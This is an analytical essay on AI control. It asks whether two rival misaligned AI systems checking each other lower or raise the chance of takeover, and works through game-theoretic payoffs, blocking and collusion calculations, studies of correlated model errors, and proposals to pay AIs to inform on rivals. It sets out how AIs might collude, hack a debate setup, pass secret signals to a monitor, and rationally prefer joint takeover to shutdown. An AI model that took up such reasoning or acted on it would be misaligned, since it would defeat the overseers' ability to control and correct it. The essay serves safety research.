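# Two rival AI systems that both want to take over: do they cancel out or add up?

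## What does it mean to set two misaligned AI systems against each other?

Developers cannot yet reliably check what goals an advanced AI system has learned in training, so some safety researchers have looked for ways to get useful work out of systems that nobody has good reason to trust. One fairly old proposal is to set such systems against each other. One system drafts a plan and another looks for flaws in it, or one argues for an answer and the other argues against it. A system that would otherwise deceive its users may find this hard to do when an equally capable rival gains from exposing it.

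Setting two AI systems against each other is easiest to defend when at least one of them is trustworthy. In the hard case, neither system, A or B, is trustworthy. Both want control over the human side, H, which consists of the developers, the people who judge the systems' work and, if the stakes are high enough, everybody else. A and B are rivals because each would rather have that control alone. The question is whether H is safer facing both A and B than facing only A.

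Here, a system "wants" an outcome if its behaviour tends to bring that outcome about. The question doesn't depend on whether A or B has experiences.

### Takeover, misalignment and collusion

Official documents mostly use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a slightly looser test, "no clear path to regaining control", and covers both cases in which humans passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it.

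Takeover is narrower, and means that an AI system, or several together, gains lasting control that humans cannot reverse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for emergency response, bases its whole classification on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible", and takeover is at the impossible end. Takeover need not mean extinction. A has taken over if humanity survives, even comfortably, only at A's discretion and with no way to regain control. H should care about the joint takeover probability, which is the chance that A takes over, B does, or both do together. An arrangement that makes A less dangerous doesn't help H if it lets B take over instead.

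A misaligned system is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect measure of what they want. In one experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right without making them right more often. A system may also learn the wrong general rule from good examples. When researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place and then moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

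According to the same document, a misaligned system could take over only if three things came together: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gives it an opening. The case of A and B assumes that both systems have the capabilities and the propensity. The proposal changes only A's environment, by putting B in it.

B then helps H by blocking, which means detecting, reporting or stopping A's attempt, and harms H by colluding. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that collusion has no universal definition but usually refers to secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. For AI systems, they extend the term to any unwanted cooperation, because an intent to collude may be hard to find in a simple program and two systems may coordinate without anything a human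 would recognise as a conversation. Their example is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to compete, even though drivers were relying on that competition. For A and B, collusion means coordinating on an outcome that serves them and defeats the purpose of the arrangement H placed them in.

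### A game with four payoffs

Game theory can compactly describe what A and B stand to gain. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which police hold two suspects in separate rooms and invite each to inform on the other. Here A and B are the suspects, H takes the place of the police, and we assume each system knows something damaging about the other. The numbers are points, and more is better.

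| | B keeps quiet | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A informs** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps quiet, A gets 5 by informing and only 3 by keeping quiet. If B informs, A gets 1 by informing and 0 by keeping quiet. So A does better by informing, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore inform and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept quiet.

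Mutual informing is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. This creates a dilemma for the prisoners but is good for H.

How good this is depends on the payoffs. If H could offer a lone informer only 2 points instead of the 5 in the table, A's best reply to a quiet B would be to keep quiet too, which earns 3. Mutual silence would then be a Nash equilibrium alongside mutual informing. The table also assumes that A and B play only once and cannot make binding promises.

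In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the two have nothing to bargain over. A contest that exactly one side must win has the same structure, because the two sides' chances of winning always add up to one and A can raise its own only by lowering B's. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, because the two players' points add up to 6 in one cell of the table and 2 in another, and they could gain the difference by bargaining. Rivalry alone does not make a game zero-sum either, since two burglars after the same painting are both better off if the guard is asleep.

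### Built arrangements and open rivalry

People who discuss AI systems checking each other often have one of two quite different situations in mind.

In a built arrangement, H chooses the players, decides what each of them sees and whether they can exchange messages, defines winning, and hands out the rewards. Examples include a debater facing an opponent and a proposer facing a critic. K. Eric Drexler, the most persistent advocate of the idea, sketches a larger version in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Competing models propose and criticise plans, humans choose a plan with advice from further competing systems, specialised agents carry it out in steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report to humans.

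Even in an arrangement H builds, H does not fully control the payoffs. H sets the rewards during training, but the payoffs represent what A and B actually value after training. If A has come to value control over H far more than winning rounds of an argument, H's scoring rule accounts for only a small part of A's payoffs.

In an open rivalry, A and B compete without a referee. Different companies or states build them, and they meet in markets, in computer networks or on a battlefield, where they compete for money, computing power and survival. Hammond and colleagues point out that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to military commanders, while developers still test their systems in isolation.

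The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun is publicly optimistic about open rivalry between AI systems. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down arguments about AI that he and other guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun argues that an AI system trying to manipulate a person will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He adds that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that advances spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The paper contrasts his view with that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that the long history of attack and countermeasure is no guide because existential risks allow no second chance. Both agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities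 will arrive and whether a population of good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

LeCun's argument is about a "good" assistant, one that is on the user's side. B is not on H's side, so the argument doesn't apply to A and B without further work.

An economic version of this optimism does allow for bad intentions. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies the theory of competition between jurisdictions, along with other standard ideas about restraining powerful agents, to a misaligned superintelligence. In his model, an acquisitive system stops short of "full predation" under fairly weak conditions. This result bears on how well people might live under such a system, but they may still be unable to remove it, which would be a takeover by the definition above.

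We can learn rather little about one of these situations from evidence about the other. A court can get at the truth by setting two self-interested lawyers against each other, but that doesn't show that two armed gangs make a neighbourhood safe.

### Where the proposal came from

Almost all the written history of this idea concerns arrangements that people set up deliberately. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea of getting trustworthy answers from checks and balances among untrustworthy systems, though publication took a while. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) is mostly about how to strip an AI system down to a compact learner with little knowledge of the world and then teach it a narrow specialty. It mentions rivalry only in a list of open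 questions, where Drexler asks whether "multilateral games among untrusted superintelligent systems" could yield solutions that humans can rely on.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* to train two agents to argue before a human judge, who declares one of them the winner. They started from a slightly different problem, that many tasks are too complicated for a human to judge directly, and based the proposal on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. They deliberately made the game zero-sum, but warned that a sufficiently strong misaligned agent could hack the system running the debate, so that the game stops being zero-sum and both agents "win forever". They noted that the other agent could win by reporting the attempt, but did not consider this a complete answer. If the hack succeeded, H would no longer set the rules,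 and the designed contest would have become something closer to open rivalry, or to an alliance.

A year later, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) took a position on the question he had left open. He argued that in a suitable design, adding more potentially untrustworthy components "can improve rather than degrade safety". A common objection was that highly capable systems would share so much knowledge and reason so much alike that several would in effect be one. Drexler replied that designers can make the systems differ in knowledge, situation and role, and that the case for inevitable collusion depends on assumptions its proponents have not stated explicitly.

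His thesis concerns only systems that answer questions, and it favours large, varied groups of them. He lists a small number of participants among the conditions that make collusion easier, so A and B alone are an unfavourable case for his thesis. The 2025 restatement also discusses using whatever imperfect alignment each system has, a more modest hope than getting safety from two systems with no alignment at all.

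The idea has since spread well beyond its original proponents. Hammond and colleagues describe several safety methods that rely on AI systems not cooperating, including adversarial training, in which one system searches for inputs that make another misbehave, and several schemes in which AI systems oversee other AI systems.

### Two intuitive answers

One natural view is that rivals check each other. B may understand what A is doing far better than H can, and B has its own reason to object, because if A takes control, B doesn't. B doesn't need to care about H for this to work, just as auditors catch fraud because they are paid to, and a defence lawyer will refute a false accusation without being especially virtuous. On this view, H gets a capable guard motivated by self-interest, which may be easier to count on than loyalty.

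The opposite reaction is that two threats are worse than one. H began with one system that would take control if it could and now has two, either of which might find an opportunity. B wants to stop A for the sake of its own success, which gives H no protection from B. The two might also join forces. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents could work together to get past safeguards that would have stopped each of them alone. In that case, the system H added to guard against A would be helping A.

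Both reactions describe possible outcomes. Which is closer to the truth depends on the payoffs, including those from outcomes H never meant to offer. It also depends on trust, because a pact against H is worth little to A if B will inform today or break the bargain once H is out of the way. Correlation between the agents matters too, since a second agent trained on the same coin levels would presumably run to the same wrong spot and be a poor critic of the first. Finally, it depends on who sets the rules, because H can try to keep the reward for a lone informer at 5 only in an arrangement that H built and still runs.

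## How does a second system change the chance that one of them takes over?

One short calculation can include both intuitive answers, that B guards against A and that B is one more threat. Nobody has measured the chance that a particular AI system takes over, so every probability in the calculation is illustrative. The calculation is useful for finding how effective blocking must be, and how rare collusion must be, for H to be safer with both systems than with A alone.

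### Two attempts and a guard on each

Suppose A on its own takes over with probability p = 0.10 in some period. H then adds B, which is equally dangerous, and we assume for now that neither system affects the other. H stays safe only if both fail, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that one of them takes over is therefore 0.19.

Now let each system block the other's attempt with probability r. An attempt that would have succeeded gets through with probability 1 − r, so each system's chance falls to p(1 − r), and the joint takeover probability is

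1 − (1 − p(1 − r))²

With r = 0.5, the joint takeover probability is 0.0975, which leaves H almost the same as with A alone. The break-even point is about r = 0.49. With r = 0.9, each system's chance is 0.01 and the joint probability is about 0.02, a fifth of the original risk.

The break-even point stays close to one half when p is small. Adding B roughly doubles the number of dangerous attempts, so blocking has to stop about half of them to return H to its value before B was added.

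The value of r depends on three steps. B has to notice the attempt and be willing to act on it, and the report or countermeasure has to work in time. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, r is 0.51, just above break-even. For r to reach 0.9, each step has to succeed about 97% of the time.

B doesn't have to be as dangerous as A, though. If H confines B so tightly that B alone would take over with probability 0.02, the pair is safer than A alone once r passes about 0.15. Giving the checker less power is an easy way to lower the chance of a takeover, as long as the checker can still see enough to block one.

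### Adding collusion

Let A and B collude with probability c, and let a colluding pair succeed with probability q. The joint takeover probability is then cq plus (1 − c) times the earlier figure. With r = 0.9 and q = 0.5, it rises quickly:

| Chance of collusion (c) | Joint takeover probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 |

If blocking works nine times out of ten, a one-in-six chance of collusion cancels its whole benefit. Even if every lone attempt were blocked (r = 1), the chance of collusion needed to cancel the benefit would rise only from 0.17 to 0.20.

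The result is sensitive to q. A c of about 0.08 would cancel the benefit if a colluding pair were certain to succeed, but it would take a c of 0.44 if the pair succeeded only one time in five. H faces a trade-off because measures that raise r can also raise q. The access that lets B block A (to logs, alarms or an off switch) would also make B a useful accomplice.

The calculation makes two important simplifications. It takes c as given, although c depends on what A and B can offer each other and whether either would believe the other's offer. It also holds p fixed, although a system that fears losing to a rival may try harder or act sooner.

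### What would H have had otherwise?

So far we have compared A alone with an unchanged A plus B. That is the right comparison for a developer who could have left B out. But a developer with fixed amounts of computing power and work may be choosing between many copies of A and a mixture of A and B. In that case, B replaces half of A's copies and resources.

The effect depends on how A's chance of taking over grows with its resources. If halving them roughly halves the chance, from 0.10 to 0.051, the chance that one of two half-sized systems takes over is 0.10 even without blocking, so any blocking makes the pair safer than A alone at full size. If takeover needs a critical mass of copies, the halved A might have a chance of only 0.02, and the chance for the pair falls to 0.04 without blocking. But if one well-placed copy is enough, halving the number hardly helps. With each system at 0.09,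 the chance for the pair is 0.17 without blocking, and r has to exceed about 0.43 for the pair to be safer than A alone at full size.

Replacement also makes collusion less harmful. Copies of A that check other copies of A may already act as one coalition, since they presumably share whatever goals A has. If B replaces half of them and then colludes with the rest, the two systems together control about as many resources as A did before. So q should be closer to 0.10 than to 0.5, and collusion returns H to roughly its old position instead of a much worse one. This makes the case for a second untrusted system considerably stronger for a developer who already runs thousands of copies of the first.

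H could instead have spent B's budget on a guard that doesn't want to take over, such as human reviewers or a weaker but trustworthy model. To lower the risk to 0.02, such a guard needs to block only 80% of A's attempts. An untrustworthy B lowers it that far only when r is 0.9 in both directions and A and B never collude.

### Similarity cuts both ways

The calculation also treats A and B as independent, but two language models trained on much of the same text by very similar methods probably aren't.

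One effect of similarity is good for H. If the same security hole would let both systems through, their successes tend to coincide, which leaves fewer separate occasions for disaster. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula for how often two such events coincide:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate probabilities and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 if the events are independent and 1 if neither ever happens without the other. The paper applies the formula to two models accepting the same false claim, but it holds for any two yes-or-no events. With both probabilities at 0.10, raising ρ from 0 to 0.4 increases the chance that both attempts succeed from 0.01 to 0.046 and reduces the chance that at least one succeeds from 0.19 to 0.154. Even perfect correlation only reduces it to 0.10, so this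 effect can at best halve the risk.

Similarity also affects the joint takeover probability by changing r. Suppose that each system makes a mistake in 10% of cases, and that B catches A's mistake whenever B doesn't make one on the same case. If their mistakes are independent, B catches 90% of A's. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, B catches only 54%. Lowering the blocking rate from 90% to 54% raises the joint takeover probability from 0.02 to 0.09, or to about 0.07 if the remaining successes also have a correlation of 0.4. As a rule of thumb, similarity helps H only if it less than doubles the share of attempts that each system misses. In this example, that share rises from 10% to 46%.

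Unlike an honest mistake, a takeover attempt by A would be designed to get past B. If B is very like A, A can test the disguise on a copy of itself, but B might recognise the trick because B would have used the same one. It's unclear which of these matters more. If B's goals are close to A's, B might also notice the attempt and excuse it. The evidence on shared mistakes bears mainly on whether B would notice, and only weakly on whether B would act.

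### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. With only two versions, disagreement serves as the alarm. In a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg, for example, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

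The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before it was tested on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases.

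About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Several programmers, for example, forgot that when three points lie on a line, one of them can have the other two in the same direction or in opposite directions. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so different training didn't prevent them. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small application, and they held that N-version programming may still work, but less well than the theory predicts. Proponents of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed the work.

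*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller. Among pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

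Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at removing such outliers. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced the number of failures only from 429 to 419, because it left the errors that programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares adding a different system with adding more copies of the same one. Across 224 programming problems and twelve models, groups of three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the reliability gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. This supports replacing some of A's copies with B, but a second model provides only part of the gain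 that independence would.

### How often language models share mistakes

Models also make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

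That last finding is bad news for H, since A and B are by assumption very capable. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model as right 67% of the time. B could therefore be biased in A's favour without a pact between them, because a judge that shares a false belief will mark it as correct.

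*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is probably the closest published test of B checking A's work. It covered 37 models and nine sets of problems. One model solved a problem, then the same model or another one accepted or rejected the solution. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution when their own solutions were generally similar to the solver's. They helped least with their own work and most with the work of a different model family. Stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those of other families, so more capable systems won't necessarily be worse at blocking each other if H chooses the pair well.

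Choosing a different supplier may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judge models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second method it rose slightly. This is because correlation accounts for only about half of the overlap in the formula, and the rest comes from how often each model is wrong. So a checker that is less similar but also less accurate may catch no more errors.

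These two models judged fixed claims separately, whereas the checkers in the experiment by Lu and colleagues judged answers that another model had produced. This may explain why changing the model family mattered more in that experiment. B is probably more like those checkers, since it would be checking what A produces.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, two judges with that correlation would provide about as much as 1.4. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human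 annotators, so some of the shared errors may come from models reading an ambiguous sentence the same way.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for groups of three or more, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all members fail together. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all of them missed the same problem 5.2% of the time, about 2.5 times as often as a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts. The estimate rests on only 17 problems. Still, it is a reason for caution about Drexler's hope that large and varied groups will provide safety, because if every member shares a blind spot, H can't remove it by adding more members.

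So H needs a B that differs from A in ways that help B catch A. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends monitors from a different model family, citing cases in which misbehaviour spread between agents. Measuring the difference directly may work better than going by family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' responses together, a rough test of whether the models produce text in similar ways. Among 38 models, pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Differences in what the responses meant did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers controlled for this measure. When they used the measure to select groups of five models, the groups' majority votes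 gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than those of equally capable groups.

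## Would each system rather share power with its rival or report it?

A well-chosen B may notice everything A does and still keep quiet. Whether B reports A depends on what B gets for reporting and what A can offer for silence. A faces the same choice about B, so working through A's choice covers both.

### A coin toss for the world

Things can end with A ruling, B ruling, or humans still in control. Suppose each system cares only about how much of the world it controls, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for full control.

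| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rules | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B rules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans stay in control | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game between the two systems isn't zero-sum, because their combined payoff is lower if humans keep control and both lose. Suppose humans are about to shut down both systems, A and B, and B proposes that they get rid of the humans together and then toss a coin for the world. If ruling is worth 1 and losing or being shut down is worth 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each system, so both should agree. A should prefer even a 1% chance of ruling to a certain shutdown.

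In a true zero-sum game, B's victory would be as bad for A as A's own victory would be good. If A values its own rule at 1, human control at 0 and B's rule at −1, the coin toss is worth 0 to A. That is no better than a shutdown, so B has nothing to tempt A with.

This is the usual objection to Drexler's hope that rivalry will keep untrustworthy systems honest, and I can't see how to refute the arithmetic behind it. A and B each need only prefer a chance of ruling to the certainty of not ruling. They don't need to share any goals or care about each other.

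H can change what A gets while humans are in charge, even if H can't change what A wants. If that led A and B each to value life under human control at 0.5, all three totals in the table would be 1 and a coin toss would gain them nothing.

### Why not ally with the humans?

Those who think the rivals would cancel out reply that humans are a third contestant. If system A's goals came out of training more or less at random, they are no closer to system B's goals than to ours. Any alliance A joins will last only until one partner can do without the other. So A has as much reason to join humans against B as to join B against humans.

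H has some advantages over B as a partner for A. H already controls the data centres and the off switches, so A and H would only have to keep that control, while A and B would have to seize it. A can also talk openly with H, which is harder to do with B when the two are plotting together.

But B offers A half the world, whereas H by default offers nothing. If A helps H defeat B, A returns to the bottom row of the table, with a value of 0, and H may well retrain it anyway. The two alliances are equally attractive only if H makes an offer too.

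The choice also depends on how capable A and B are. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an essay that deliberately overstates its case to provoke disagreement, distinguishes two situations. In the first, a system of roughly human ability is too weak to seize power even with the help of every other existing AI. It would have to bet on some future AI that has promised it nothing and may not care about debts, so humans look like the safer partner. In the second, two systems well above human level could take power together. They may understand each other's training, find ways to talk in secret, and see an alliance as the obvious move because neither is in charge. The essay's outlook is much less optimistic for this second situation, which is closer to that of A and B.

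### What an informer costs

Let R be the value to A of the reward for informing, and assume for now that H always pays and that a report always stops B. If A colludes instead, the joint attempt succeeds with probability q. Success gives A a share of the world worth s, and failure leaves A with f. A informs when

R > q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose that q is 0.5, A's share is half the world, and a failed attempt leaves A with nothing, so f is 0. The answer then depends almost entirely on how A values additional resources.

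If value is linear in resources, half the world is worth 0.5 to A, and an even chance of getting it through collusion is worth 0.25. H would therefore have to offer A a quarter of the world to inform. In principle H should be willing to do so, since keeping three quarters of the world for certain is better for most people than an even chance of all of it or nothing. But B gets nothing if A informs, so B should be willing to offer A most of the winnings. If B offered 90%, H would have to offer A 45% of the world. If B offered nearly everything, H would have to give up almost half the world, and would on average be no better off than without the deal. The compensation essay predicts a bidding war of this kind and says it is unclear where it would settle.

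H needs only one informer, so it can reduce the reward needed to persuade A by promising it to whichever system reports first. A then has to allow for the chance t that B reports before the attempt begins, which reduces the value of A's silence to (1 − t) × q × s. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will report, the reward needed falls from 0.25 to 0.125. B can make the same calculation about A, so each system's suspicion gives the other more reason to be suspicious. This helps H only as long as the two systems can't reassure each other, for instance by reading each other's code.

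Now suppose A is easily satisfied. One percent of the world's resources already gives A 0.9 of the maximum possible value, and half the world gives 0.99. Informing for a 1% reward is worth 0.9, and colluding is worth 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.5. A therefore informs, and would do so unless the chance of a successful takeover rose above 91%. B can't change this much by offering more, because even the whole world would add only 0.01 to the value of A's share.

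So H would want to know which sort of system A is. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which is about systems that strategically hide their misalignment, gives examples of goals that would take few resources to satisfy. A might care about its own well-being, or about a present-day cause such as animal welfare, or might want paperclips without caring very much how many. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce goals like these. H could satisfy even a system with linear values if that system's prospects were poor enough, but at q = 0.01 H would still have to offer it half a percent of the world.

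### If A dreads B

So far we have assumed that A is indifferent between losing to B and losing to humans. But A might find B's rule much worse. For example, B might delete A and undo everything A cares about, while humans might leave A running in a reduced role.

If B's rule is worth −d to A and A's own rule is worth 1, a successful plot followed by a coin toss for control is worth (1 − d)/2 to A. If the plot's chance of success, q, is 0.5, raising d from 0 to 0.5 halves the reward A needs to report the plot, from 0.25 to 0.125. At d = 1, the game is zero-sum from A's side because B's rule is as bad for A as A's own rule is good, so any reward is enough. Above d = 1, A would report the plot without a reward.

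Dread also makes a peaceful division of the world less attractive to A, because B might later take A's half. If d is 1, a one-in-three chance of this reduces the expected value of A's half share to zero.

It's harder to see how H could create dread. The compensation essay suggests varying the data, the architecture or the random starting point of training, so that a later system doesn't end up with the same unwanted goals as an earlier one. That would help if it worked, because an A that shares B's goals gains from B's victory without any deal. But different goals only lower the value A places on B's rule to about 0. To get it well below 0, H would need to give B goals that A actively hates, which is difficult because H's original problem was that it couldn't choose the systems' goals.

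### Would A believe the offer?

A reward is worth nothing to A if A doesn't expect to receive it. If A thinks H will deliver the reward with probability h, the left side of the condition becomes h × R. The easily satisfied A still informs if h is above 0.55. If h is 0.5, the linear A informs only if H offers it half the world instead of a quarter.

The compensation essay proposes compensating systems in two stages. A system that admits to being misaligned would immediately get something such as computing time in a secure environment or money for a cause it favours. It would get much more once humans had solved alignment and could check whether it had cooperated. Humans would have to offer something the system already wants rather than use the ordinary reward signal of training, because rewarding confessions in training would teach systems to confess whether or not they were misaligned.

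Redwood Research suggests putting the money in a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests, so that A would mainly have to trust the trustees rather than the company that trained it. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether A had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research hopes to buy, among other things, the secret signal one system uses to get another, acting as its monitor, to let something pass, which would be the right thing for H to buy.

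A would still have good reasons to doubt the offer. *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what an AI system remembers and perceives, so A can hardly check whether the foundation exists. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* adds that developers regularly put models through staged scenarios to see whether they misbehave, and a genuine offer would look a lot like one of these tests. It is also unclear who is entitled to make the offer, since *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that living people, let alone the staff of one company, have no authority to commit the resources of the far future. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* worries that companies making promises they can't come close to guaranteeing might damage the credibility of human promises in general.

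For these reasons the taxonomy favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon. That seems sensible, but it mostly rules out deals with the linear A, because nobody can hand over a quarter of the world.

But A's doubts about H have to be weighed against its doubts about B. If A can't trust humans, who can negotiate openly and have some record of keeping promises, it is a little odd to assume A will trust a rival that also wants to take over.

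Transformer describes an experiment that gives some early evidence on whether offers change what models do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, instead of deceiving them about those tasks. In one version, an objection could also earn up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers did donate the money. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. I read this as mild evidence that an alternative to deception helps, and as almost no evidence about payment. The experiment also involved only one model, which had no rival to report and no prospect of taking over.

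Paying A to report B creates a further problem, because it removes one dangerous system but leaves the other in place with a reward to spend. The compensation essay therefore rules out giving A free control of anything useful for a takeover, and the taxonomy treats payments that A can spend freely and that bring lasting influence as the riskiest. An easily satisfied A may not mind such restrictions, but a linear A wants the kind of payment that H shouldn't make. An A that already owns a quarter of the world would be well placed to go after the rest.

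### The reward chest

The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a blunter objection in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* It describes a hypothetical city of sociopaths, split into warring factions and nominally governed by a few children. The children use a chest of treasure to pay any sociopath who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

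Growing capability raises q, the chance that a plot succeeds, and lowers h, because H can pay only while H still holds the chest. At q = 0.95, colluding is worth 0.94 even to the easily satisfied A, which is more than the 0.9 from a perfectly reliable reward, so no modest payment is enough. At q = 0.2 and h = 0.8, however, informing is worth 0.72 and colluding only about 0.2. So I think the objection is correct about systems that can take over almost at will, but mostly doesn't apply to weaker ones. Rewards would be useful only for a limited period, and H would need to notice when that period was ending.

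If Anyone Builds It also argues that the danger peaks when H is close to working out, with A and B's help, how to build a superintelligence that really is on the side of humans. Success would permanently end A and B's chances of taking over, so they can no longer just wait and will look especially hard for ways to collude.

The pressure seems real to me, but H's promises also become more believable when humans are about to have a trustworthy superintelligence. They will soon be able to check who helped them and to reward those helpers generously while giving up little themselves. For an easily satisfied A, this could be the best time to inform on its rival. But the argument still holds for a linear A, because its likely reward is tiny compared with what it is about to lose forever.

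### What leniency did to cartels

For decades, governments have rewarded conspirators who betray each other. One example is the leniency programme for cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. The first member to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, while the others face heavy fines. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel, according to Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*.

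The most encouraging result for H comes from a laboratory experiment in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues. When the first participant to report got immunity, high fines strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of discovering one by themselves. The fear that a partner would report first apparently deterred people, and t plays the same role in A's calculation. H may likewise have little chance of discovering a pact between A and B without help.

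Evidence from real cartels is more mixed, partly because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, addressed this problem by modeling how the number of cartels discovered should change after a new policy. The number should rise at first if the policy improves detection, then fall if it also deters new cartels. American cases over a 20-year span fitted that pattern after the government strengthened its leniency policy in 1993.

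Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied a longer period, 1961 to 2013, during which the United States prosecuted more than 500 cartels. They found that the stronger policy had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, and was only somewhat associated with fewer new cartels. On average, the cartels had five members and lasted about six years, so quite large conspiracies held together for a long time.

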